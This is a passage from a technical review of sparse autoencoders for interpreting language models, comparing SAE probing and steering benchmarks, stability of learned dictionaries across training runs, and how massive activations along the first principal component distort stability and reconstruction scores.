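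The result of such a comparison can depend on how strong the competing method is. Most of these probes used only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token, the probes beat the last-token alternatives on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the comparison included a better alternative that also used every token.

SAEs have also done badly at steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave a zero overall.

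Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. This method needs almost no training, but it does require labelled examples. It also detected concepts better than SAEs did.

The concepts in AxBench came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. If a description is wrong, the latent will fail the test even if it steers well toward the concept it actually represents. The other methods don't have this problem, because they learn each concept from examples or from the prompt.

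Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore chose and labelled latents using Stack Exchange posts instead, which their authors tag with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. After removing rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose the steering strength separately for each pair.

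On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights, did in AxBench. Prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier. The selection also keeps only concepts that some latent already fits well, while a user may want one that no latent fits. The result is good evidence that poor labels held SAEs back in AxBench, but not that SAEs can match finetuning on an arbitrary concept.

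Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference between SAEs with high and low L0. Selecting the right latents may have a larger effect than the sparsity setting. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining latents with similar representations. Differences in how strongly methods intervene can also distort a comparison, so *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) tests its method at matched amounts of change to the model's output.

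### When usefulness is not enough

Critics can object that usefulness doesn't give a single ranking of designs, because different designs do best on different tasks. No version of Nelson and colleagues' SAE was best on all four of their practical tests. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and argue against combining their measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. That is a reasonable answer for someone with a single task, but a group that publishes SAEs for others has to choose before it knows how people will use them. It can still release several sizes and sparsity levels, as DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

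Benchmarks can also be too noisy to separate similar designs. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several values of L0 and looking for an improvement across the range. They also note that some differences are large, with Matryoshka SAEs leading by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Benchmarks can therefore still support a choice between very different designs.

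The most useful method may not be an SAE at all, which is a more awkward problem for pragmatists. If a user already has labels for a concept, a simple classifier will usually detect it at least as well as an SAE, and a prompt is a better way to add it to the model's output. The pragmatists' best reply is that SAEs are mainly useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues found some support for this in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be mislabelled.

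However, ordinary logistic regression revealed the same kind of errors once they knew to look. The SAE was useful as a source of the idea, which a benchmark built on existing labels does not measure. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a few earlier studies in which SAEs helped with a practical task. In one, switching off latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce.

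Auditing a model for safety requires more of a decomposition than exploring the model does. Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers verify that "a model will never lie". A convenient but incomplete decomposition can't support such a claim. Pragmatists can reply that the other criteria don't guarantee a full list either, since the recovery theorems depend on conditions that real SAEs don't meet, and two runs that agree can miss the same feature.

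They can also point out that an auditor doesn't need a unique dictionary to test a particular latent. Jørgensen and Hansen note that steering is a causal experiment, so it can confirm that a latent's label describes its effect on the model and not just a quirk of the dataset. But this works only for latents the auditor has found. If a search for a latent related to lying finds nothing, the model may have no such feature, or the SAE may have missed it. Training more SAEs would make the search more thorough, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about a third of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the eight other runs.

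## Whether repeatable features are correct features

A latent that appears in only one training run could be a mistake, a real feature that the other runs missed, or one of several equally good ways to describe part of the activations. Which of these is likely depends on how repeatability relates to correctness. It is easy to confuse the claim that correct features repeat, which would mean an unstable latent must be wrong, with the claim that repeated features are correct, which would mean researchers can trust a stable latent.

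### Do correct features always repeat?

Nelson and colleagues rely on the first claim when they call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering true features. If every run found the true features, the runs would agree, so disagreement means that some runs missed them. This argument is valid if there is only one correct dictionary and the SAE has exactly enough latents for it. As noted earlier, it can fail when there are too few or too many latents. It can also fail when a concept takes up several dimensions, because there may then be more than one correct dictionary.

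Suppose a concept's activations lie evenly around a circle, and three latents with non-negative values represent it. One run learns atoms at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point on the circle lies on an atom or between two neighbouring ones, so one or two latents are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Another run learns atoms at 60°, 180° and 300° and reconstructs the circle equally well, with the same L0 and the same average L1 penalty. Each atom's nearest counterpart in the other run is 60° away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so at the usual cutoff of 0.7 the two dictionaries have no latents in common, even though neither is wrong.

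Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a milder ambiguity in hierarchies. If a latent $j$ for poodles is active only when a latent $i$ for dogs is also active, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides use the same two latents on the same inputs, but the poodle atom points in a different direction. If the original atoms are perpendicular unit vectors and $\lambda = 1.5$, the two poodle atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.55. An L1 penalty would favour one version over the other, but a limit on the number of active latents wouldn't. Two runs could therefore agree on every input that contains a poodle and still appear to have learned different features.

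### Mistakes that repeat

Repeatable features need not be correct. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. It needs no random seed, so it gives the same directions every time on the same data, up to sign. Suppose each activation is one of two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, or the negative of one, with all four possibilities equally common. PCA always returns one direction midway between the features, about 27° from each, and a second perpendicular to the first, so neither direction matches a feature.

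An even simpler example is a decoder frozen at one set of random directions, which would give every run the same dictionary. Frozen random atoms reconstructed moderately well in Korznikov and colleagues' test, so a stable design with a fair reconstruction score may not have learned any directions.

Ordinary SAEs can repeat mistakes across seeds because every run minimises the same loss. For example, when L0 is too low, latents that mix correlated features lower the loss. A small dictionary can have a similar effect. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for true features. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the atom for the prefix "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. The atoms for "ap" and "as" contained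 similar amounts of "a".

Peng and colleagues explain this as feature splitting, which is efficient when an SAE has too few latents to represent both levels of a hierarchy. The random seed doesn't affect which solution is best, so separate runs should tend to learn the same mixtures. The example doesn't directly test whether they do, and the latents of the largest SAE could also be mixtures.

Redundant atoms can also raise a stability score. When Choi and colleagues left out their method's penalty on similar atoms, the average similarity between dictionaries trained on CLIP activations rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But 5,564 of the 12,288 atoms were near-copies of others, and removing the copies lowered the score.

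Even so, stability and correctness often go together. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on 16 synthetic datasets, which differed in the number of features and in how unequal their frequencies were. Agreement between dictionaries correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features, and the correlation for codes was 0.99. But each feature was active independently of the others, so the data contained none of the correlations or hierarchies that can make the same mistake lower the loss in every run. Choi and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't establish recovery.

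Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed, because a mistake caused by one dataset's correlations should disappear in a dataset without them. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match, depending on the pair of collections. For PCA, the figure was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. A comparison on the same data would miss this weakness of PCA.

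They had predicted the overlap from a theorem they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all but the $m$ most common features. Under their conditions, a dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Features that are common enough in two datasets should therefore appear in both dictionaries. The conditions include the correct number of active features and a loss close to the best possible. Each feature must also sometimes be active without any given other feature. Some correlations hold in almost all text, however, and changing the dataset won't expose mistakes that depend on those.

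### How often a latent reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. All of them saw the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If $d_i$ is the latent's atom and $d_j^{(s)}$ is atom $j$ of SAE $s$, its estimated reappearance probability is

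$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their published tables, which differ slightly for this set-up, 45–52% of latents are stable, 8–10% are unstable, and roughly four in ten are neither.

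As a control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had far fewer stable latents, although automated descriptions of their latents could still score well. The high stability in the main experiment therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned, even if the individual latents aren't its true features.

The researchers then tested how much the two groups matter by setting latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. This more than offsets the difference in frequency, although stable latents also had more of the largest values. They repeated the test with ten random selections for each number of latents. Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and made next-token predictions only modestly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable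 latents harmed both much more.

Stable and unstable latents also differed in what they responded to. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "wr" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Among latents with reasonably accurate automated descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for the unstable group and 11.3% for the stable group. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for the unstable group and 32.0% for the stable group. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy.

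The unstable latents could still be correct. GPT-2 receives text as words and fragments of words, so it may well have true features for spelling, and a rare true feature would have little effect on average error. Some unstable latents that lie along the dominant direction of the activations also matter a great deal.

### Different atoms in a shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They first estimated how many dimensions each group of atoms occupies. Let $q_k$ be the singular values of the matrix of atoms, divided by their sum. The effective rank is

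$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big),$$

which equals $m$ for atoms spread evenly over $m$ dimensions and is lower if a few directions dominate. They used equal numbers of atoms from each group and tried a stricter definition of both groups as well. The effective rank was 0.59–0.65 of the 768 dimensions for unstable atoms and 0.80–0.81 for stable ones.

The next step was to compare the regions across runs. They found the $r$ directions that best capture the unstable atoms of run $a$, then measured how much of run $s$'s unstable atoms those directions capture:

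$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}.$$

The columns of $X_s$ are the unstable atoms of run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the $r$ directions. Directions from another run did almost as well as a run's own. A linear classifier trained to pick out unstable atoms in one run worked almost as well in another, with an F1 of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every atom unstable.

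These regions are large. An effective rank of 0.59–0.65 corresponds to about 450–500 dimensions, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the atoms' squared length on average. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't include this baseline. The unstable atoms might also favour the same directions in every run only because the activations vary most along them. The classifier is better evidence for a shared region, because it shows that unstable atoms differ from the other atoms in a similar way in each run. But it doesn't show that the atoms in one run are a valid substitute for those in another.

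Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could make latents unstable, using synthetic activations generated from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly. Still, the subspaces these latents spanned in different runs were more similar than random subspaces.

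Although this experiment reproduces the pattern, its unstable latents were not equally correct descriptions, because the plane contained 20 definite features that the SAEs did not recover. Many latents probably also pointed partly out of the plane. Two random directions in a plane have a similarity of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time. If another run had just five atoms at random angles in the plane, a latent there would have a match about 77% of the time, but the observed rate was 25%.

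The data also contained enough information to find some of the missing features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations that contained one feature from the plane and activated exactly one unstable latent. They then added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's contribution. If the SAE has the other features right, this sum is the missing true feature. They grouped the sums into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as atoms, which recovered some of the missing directions. In this case, the SAEs had found approximately the right region but had learned the wrong atoms.

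### A dictionary made from stable latents

If stable latents account for most of an SAE's reconstruction, it should be possible to build a dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After training on only about 2 million tokens, the resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the atoms least likely to reappear did worse than a randomly initialized SAE with the same amount of training.

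On SAEBench, the pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary one at sparse probing with one latent (0.673 against 0.656) and automated interpretability (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse at spurious correlation removal (0.258 against 0.269) and targeted probe perturbation (0.090 against 0.107). These results show that a more repeatable dictionary can reconstruct just as well, though making one requires training several SAEs first. They aren't evidence that the dictionary is more correct, because pooling keeps whatever repeats, including mistakes that lower the loss in every run.

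The brief training also moved some atoms toward directions that were less likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions can help with reconstruction and aren't just random leftovers.

### Concepts with several valid descriptions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue that we should expect instability if concepts are curves or surfaces, because several dictionaries can describe the same shape. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that days of the week formed a circle, temperatures a line and colours a curved surface. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that position along the curve affects the model's output, although moving between two separate features might also change the output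 gradually.

They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the shape's subspace and reconstructs all of it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own section of the shape, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the shape.

Runs can differ in how they orient the atoms within the subspace and, with shattering or dilution rather than capture, also in how they divide the shape into sections. On synthetic mixtures of 48 shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when $k$ was about 4. Lower values led to shattering and higher values to dilution. Five designs trained on Llama activations mostly showed dilution, needing many more latents to reconstruct a shape than its subspace had dimensions.

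Bhalla and her co-authors also compared different SAEs using optimal transport, a method that matches one set of points to another with the smallest total mismatch. The atoms of different SAEs matched poorly. Their latent values matched only slightly better on random inputs, but matched well when all the inputs came from a single shape. They conclude that SAEs share the shapes but not the individual latents.

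The agreement on a shape is weaker support for the paper's explanation of instability than it seems, because the paper compared SAEs of different designs rather than different seeds of the same design. Good reconstruction alone could also produce this agreement, since, as the paper points out, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry.

Peng and colleagues explain the shapes differently. They show that features with one direction each can produce a curve if their activations are correlated in the right way, even when the directions are unrelated. Small groups of their latents reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. If their explanation is right, there could be a single correct dictionary, and disagreement over it would be a mistake.

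They also found that about 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained. This much agreement would be surprising if SAEs could divide most concepts in many equally good ways. But the result comes from embedding models, and it doesn't show what the other 30% are.

### Scoring subspaces instead of latents

If several sets of atoms can describe one concept, a fairer stability score might compare the subspaces that groups of latents span. Both runs in the circle example would then correctly get a perfect score, but so would many wrong dictionaries. The mixed dictionary described earlier, with atoms $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, spans the same plane as the true features $f_1$ and $f_2$. Mixing features within a group doesn't usually change its subspace, so the score would miss one of the main mistakes that SAEs make.

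The score would also be uninformative for large groups of features, because any two dictionaries that span all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations span the same subspace. Groups would therefore have to be small, and researchers would have to compare their scores with those of random subspaces of the same size.

Forming the groups is also difficult. The atoms that span a concept can be nearly perpendicular, so similarity between atoms is a poor guide to which ones belong together. Bhalla and her co-authors tried five measures on latents for colours, days and temperature. The best were how often two latents are active together and how strongly they are directly linked in an Ising model, a statistical model that separates direct from indirect links. The test was small, with only three latents for each concept.

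A subspace score is also less relevant to how people use SAEs. Researchers label and steer individual latents, and knowing that a subspace is stable doesn't show them which direction in it to label or amplify. It would make more sense to score single latents first and use subspaces only for those without a match. A good subspace score would then justify studying those latents as a group, but each one would still count as unstable.

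### Separating wrong latents from alternative descriptions

Suppose two runs learn different atoms for what seems to be the same small subspace. One test would be to swap these groups of atoms between the two SAEs and refit the codes. If the groups describe the subspace equally well, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents should stay about the same in both SAEs. If one group consistently does better, the other run probably settled on a worse solution. Both groups could still be wrong even if they score equally.

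The distribution of the data within the subspace would help with that. Activations that cluster along a few directions are evidence for a particular set of atoms, while an even spread around a circle is not evidence for any set. The clustering test on synthetic data used this kind of evidence, and it pointed to wrong latents. Gerasimov and colleagues knew how many features were missing from that data's latents and which activations contained one of them. The test would be harder to run on GPT-2, where this isn't known.

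Training for longer is a weaker test of the two explanations. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens, so too little training can't explain all the instability. But both explanations predict that some would remain, because a run can stay stuck at a wrong solution, and if several solutions are equally good, longer training needn't bring runs to the same one.

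Training SAEs with larger dictionaries can help identify real features that some runs missed. If an unmatched latent reappears in most of the larger SAEs, it probably represents something that the smaller ones didn't always have room for. If the larger SAEs replace it with several latents that reappear reliably, it was more likely a mixture of features.

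## Which sparsity penalties and constraints give repeatable dictionaries

The two seed studies described earlier have conflicting results on repeatability. Paulo and Belrose found L1 latents more repeatable than TopK latents, while Song and colleagues ranked TopK first and L1 last.

### Why the two seed studies disagree

The two comparisons differ in many ways. Paulo and Belrose used GPT-2, controlled for sparsity, and counted only latents whose atom and encoder row both matched. Song and colleagues used other models, averaged the similarity of atoms over the whole dictionary, and chose each design's sparsity setting by its agreement score. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among Gated SAEs, which use an L1 loss too, than among TopK SAEs.

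A third study lets us test whether the choice of language model explains the disagreement. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained five designs on eight language models, including both that Song and colleagues used. In the table below, Song and colleagues' scores are PW-MCC values, and Delisle and Tan's percentages are sharing rates at the 0.7 cutoff.

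| Design | Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan | Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 49.0% | 0.79 | 58.0% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 44.5% | 0.74 | 60.3% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 46.4% | 0.70 | 57.2% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 44.7% | 0.74 | 61.2% |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 78.1% | 0.57 | 71.3% |

On the same two models, L1 came last in one comparison and first in Delisle and Tan's, where it also came first on the other six models. The two comparisons used nearby layers (6 and 8 on Pythia, 13 and 12 on Gemma), so the choice of language model doesn't explain the disagreement. Delisle and Tan repeated their comparison with more similar sparsity, about 59 active latents for L1 and 64 for TopK, and the gap hardly changed, so a difference in L0 doesn't explain L1's lead in their experiment.

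The treatment of rarely active latents is a more likely explanation. Dead latents lowered the scores that Song and colleagues reported, and their L1 SAEs on Pythia had many. If the live latents in those SAEs agreed as well as TopK's average of 0.82, and the dead ones matched no better than random directions, just over half of the dictionary would have to be dead for the average to fall to 0.47, and the average alone doesn't show whether that many were.

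Delisle and Tan counted only latents active on more than about 0.09% of tokens. This cutoff excluded fewer than 1% of the latents in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. It would probably exclude most latents in the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on the same model, where about three quarters of matched pairs included a latent active on less than 0.12% of tokens. So the two studies measured agreement among latents with very different activation frequencies.

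The choice of score could matter too. If half of a design's latents match perfectly and the other half have a similarity of 0.65, the average is 0.825, but the sharing rate at a cutoff of 0.7 is only 50%. If every latent has a similarity of 0.72, the average is lower but the sharing rate is 100%. The similarity groups that Song and colleagues published for TopK on Pythia imply that between about 54% and 83% of latents would pass the 0.7 cutoff, so their average of 0.82 is compatible with a sharing rate not far above the 49% in the table.

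Song and colleagues' dictionaries were five to seven times as large as Delisle and Tan's, but the effect of this difference is harder to assess because none of the three studies compared L1 and TopK at several widths on the same model. As noted earlier, width and training length both affect agreement between TopK SAEs, but they could reverse the ranking of L1 and TopK only if they affected L1 SAEs differently. In Song and colleagues' training curves, BatchTopK started behind Gated but later overtook it, so training length can change a ranking.

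In the study by Song and colleagues, the L1 SAE with the highest agreement on Pythia had the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. But settings that raise agreement can make an SAE worse in other ways. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-1.4B and kept increasing it, the sharing rate eventually rose from 62.5% to 92.8%. By then the average number of active latents had fallen from 64 to 8 and the reconstruction error had more than doubled.

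The easiest way to investigate the dispute would be to compute both scores on the same SAEs, with and without the rarely active latents. Anyone who still has the trained SAEs could do this without training new ones.

### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan mainly studied a different problem. The latents with the largest effect on a model's predictions can be the least repeatable. They ranked latents by how much the next-token loss increased when each one alone was set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random.

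They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Language models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. Because these values are so large, activations vary mostly along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models in the study, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

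Any SAE that reconstructs the activations well has to reconstruct their first principal component (PC1), but TopK SAEs do so with different latents in each run. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. A tile's atom is only partly aligned with PC1, and several tiles have to combine to reproduce PC1. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. Half of the dictionaries also had one or two atoms that pointed nearly along PC1, and those recurred in every run.

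### Why an L1 penalty breaks the tie

Let $v$ be a unit vector along PC1, and suppose that an activation is simply $av$, with $a > 0$. A latent whose atom is $v$ can reconstruct it exactly with the value $a$. Two other atoms can do the same:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. If both latents have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is $av$.

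Both solutions have zero error, so their TopK loss is the same as long as $k$ is at least 2. There are infinitely many such pairs, because $u$ can point in any direction perpendicular to $v$. If one run learns a pair based on $u$ and another a pair based on a direction $u'$ perpendicular to $u$, the atoms of the two runs have a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$, which is 0.25 at $\theta = 60°$, far below the usual cutoff.

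An L1 penalty distinguishes the two solutions. The single latent costs $a$, while the pair costs

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta} + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta} = \frac{a}{\cos\theta},$$

which is $2a$ at 60°. The same holds for any number of latents. Suppose that unit-length atoms $d_j$ with non-negative values $z_j$ reconstruct $x$ exactly, and let $e = x/\lVert x \rVert$. Then

$$\lVert x \rVert = \sum_j z_j\,(e \cdot d_j) \le \sum_j z_j.$$

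The two sides are equal only if every active atom points along $x$. Any cancellation between atoms makes the penalty larger than necessary.

The same geometry explains why tiles rank as so important. Setting both latents of the pair to zero leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Setting only one to zero leaves

$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta},$$

which is larger than $a^2$ when $\theta$ exceeds 60° and reaches $8.3a^2$ at 80°. Without its partner, the remaining latent adds a large component along $u$ that was never in the activation.

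To check this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. In four models, this alone reproduced 88–100% of the average increase in loss. These latents' high importance scores therefore mostly reflect the damage from disrupting a cancellation and are poor evidence that the model uses the tile's direction.

### Adding an L1 term to TopK

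Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by adding a penalty $\beta\lVert z \rVert_1$ to the TopK loss on GPT-2, with five seeds for each value of $\beta$. The last column shows the FVU outside PC1.

| $\beta$ | Sharing, 50 most important | Sharing, whole dictionary | L0 | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 0.1387 |
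| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 0.1387 |

An L1 penalty of 0.3 made nearly all the most important latents repeatable, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Across the whole dictionary, repeatability rose much less, by 11.5 percentage points. The shrinkage that L1 usually causes was evidently too small here to harm reconstruction.

The penalised SAEs don't quite match the derivation, which suggests that one aligned atom would simply replace the tiles. The number of atoms partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and the sharing rate among them from 3% to 72%. These atoms still made up 73% of the 50 most important latents.

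A common component along PC1 doesn't explain the improved match either. When Delisle and Tan removed that component from the matched atoms, the penalty still raised their average similarity from 0.165 to 0.831. The derivation covers only activations that lie entirely along PC1. In a real activation, the penalty acts on the whole code, which may be why it also made the atoms agree in other directions.

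They also tried to avoid tiles by starting one atom along PC1, without changing the loss function. Sharing among the 50 most important latents rose from 5.5% to 68%, and the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1. But the median FVU outside PC1 rose from 0.149 to 0.165, so the two kinds of solution did not perform exactly equally well on real activations. These SAEs also had fewer latents that were active often enough to count (2,106 against 2,864), which may account for some of the extra error.

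The penalty strength may need to be retuned for each training set-up. In the first GPT-2 experiment, $\beta = 0.3$ worked almost perfectly. In a second experiment, which also clipped large gradients, the same value left an average of only 0.05 active latents per input, and the autoencoder explained none of the variance outside PC1.

### Five designs on eight models

Delisle and Tan then compared the sharing rate of the 50 most important latents across designs. Their JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them.

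| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87% | 96.5% |
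| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

L1 reached at least 95% on every model. In the six models with the most variance along PC1, the important latents of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs repeated less often than the dictionary as a whole. This did not happen in either Gemma model for any design. The relation to PC1 is only approximate, since TopK did much better on Llama than on the Pythia models despite a similar share of variance along PC1. The massive activations in Llama are concentrated at the special token that begins each text, and fewer of the important latents there are tiles.

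The Gated results vary the most because the penalty in a Gated SAE applies only to the gates, so it gives no gradient to the parameters that affect only the size of active values. In a further experiment on GPT-2, adding a penalty of 0.3 on the latent values raised sharing among important latents from 11% to 98%. A penalty of 0.1 raised sharing to 89% when it updated only the magnitude parameters, but left it at 10% when it updated only the shared encoder. This is good evidence that penalizing the size of latent values makes the important latents repeatable. Sparsity alone doesn't have this effect, since all five designs produce sparse codes.

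Gated SAEs were also sensitive to the strength of their ordinary penalty. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. The table shows only one setting per design, which is not enough to rank Gated SAEs reliably.

The low scores for TopK depend partly on the definition of importance. Zero may be an unnatural value for a latent that is normally active, so Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active value with another positive value that the latent takes elsewhere. With this ranking, 83% of the important TopK latents in GPT-2 were shared, and removing PC1 before training raised the figure only to 85%. On Pythia-1.4B, the figure was still just 27.5%.

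Token position also matters. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the ranking loss raised sharing among important TopK latents from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining. It also cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, which means that much of the problem in GPT-2 comes from the first token of each text. In Qwen, however, PC1 still accounted for 99.7% of the variance after the first position was removed.

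### High scores that hide large errors

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If $w_1$ is its share of the variance, the total FVU is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error everywhere else:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero and

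$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) held 99.888% of the variance in the test data. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. That unexplained fraction is about 890 times the reported one, which is measured over the total variance. On GPT-2, the ratio was 32.

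If two designs both reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, the distortion shrinks their errors by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But it can still make a large improvement look negligible. For example, one change in training removed a third of Qwen's error outside PC1 but raised the explained variance only from 99.963% to 99.976%.

The ranking can change when a method reconstructs PC1 less precisely. One such method is whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that their variance is more even across directions. On Qwen, it reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4% but made the total error 2.4 times as large, so someone using only the standard score would have rejected it.

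Published SAEs are often less affected, because many developers normalise the activations or leave out the extreme ones. The error outside PC1 was typically 2–5% higher than the total error for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about twice the total error for Gemma Scope 2, a later collection. The ratio of the two errors is therefore worth checking for each SAE, which requires only the activations and their reconstructions.

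### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called bypass, which leaves the sparsity rule unchanged. They subtract each centred activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the large values it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to use latents to represent them. In ordinary TopK SAEs, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations had atoms at least slightly aligned with PC1.

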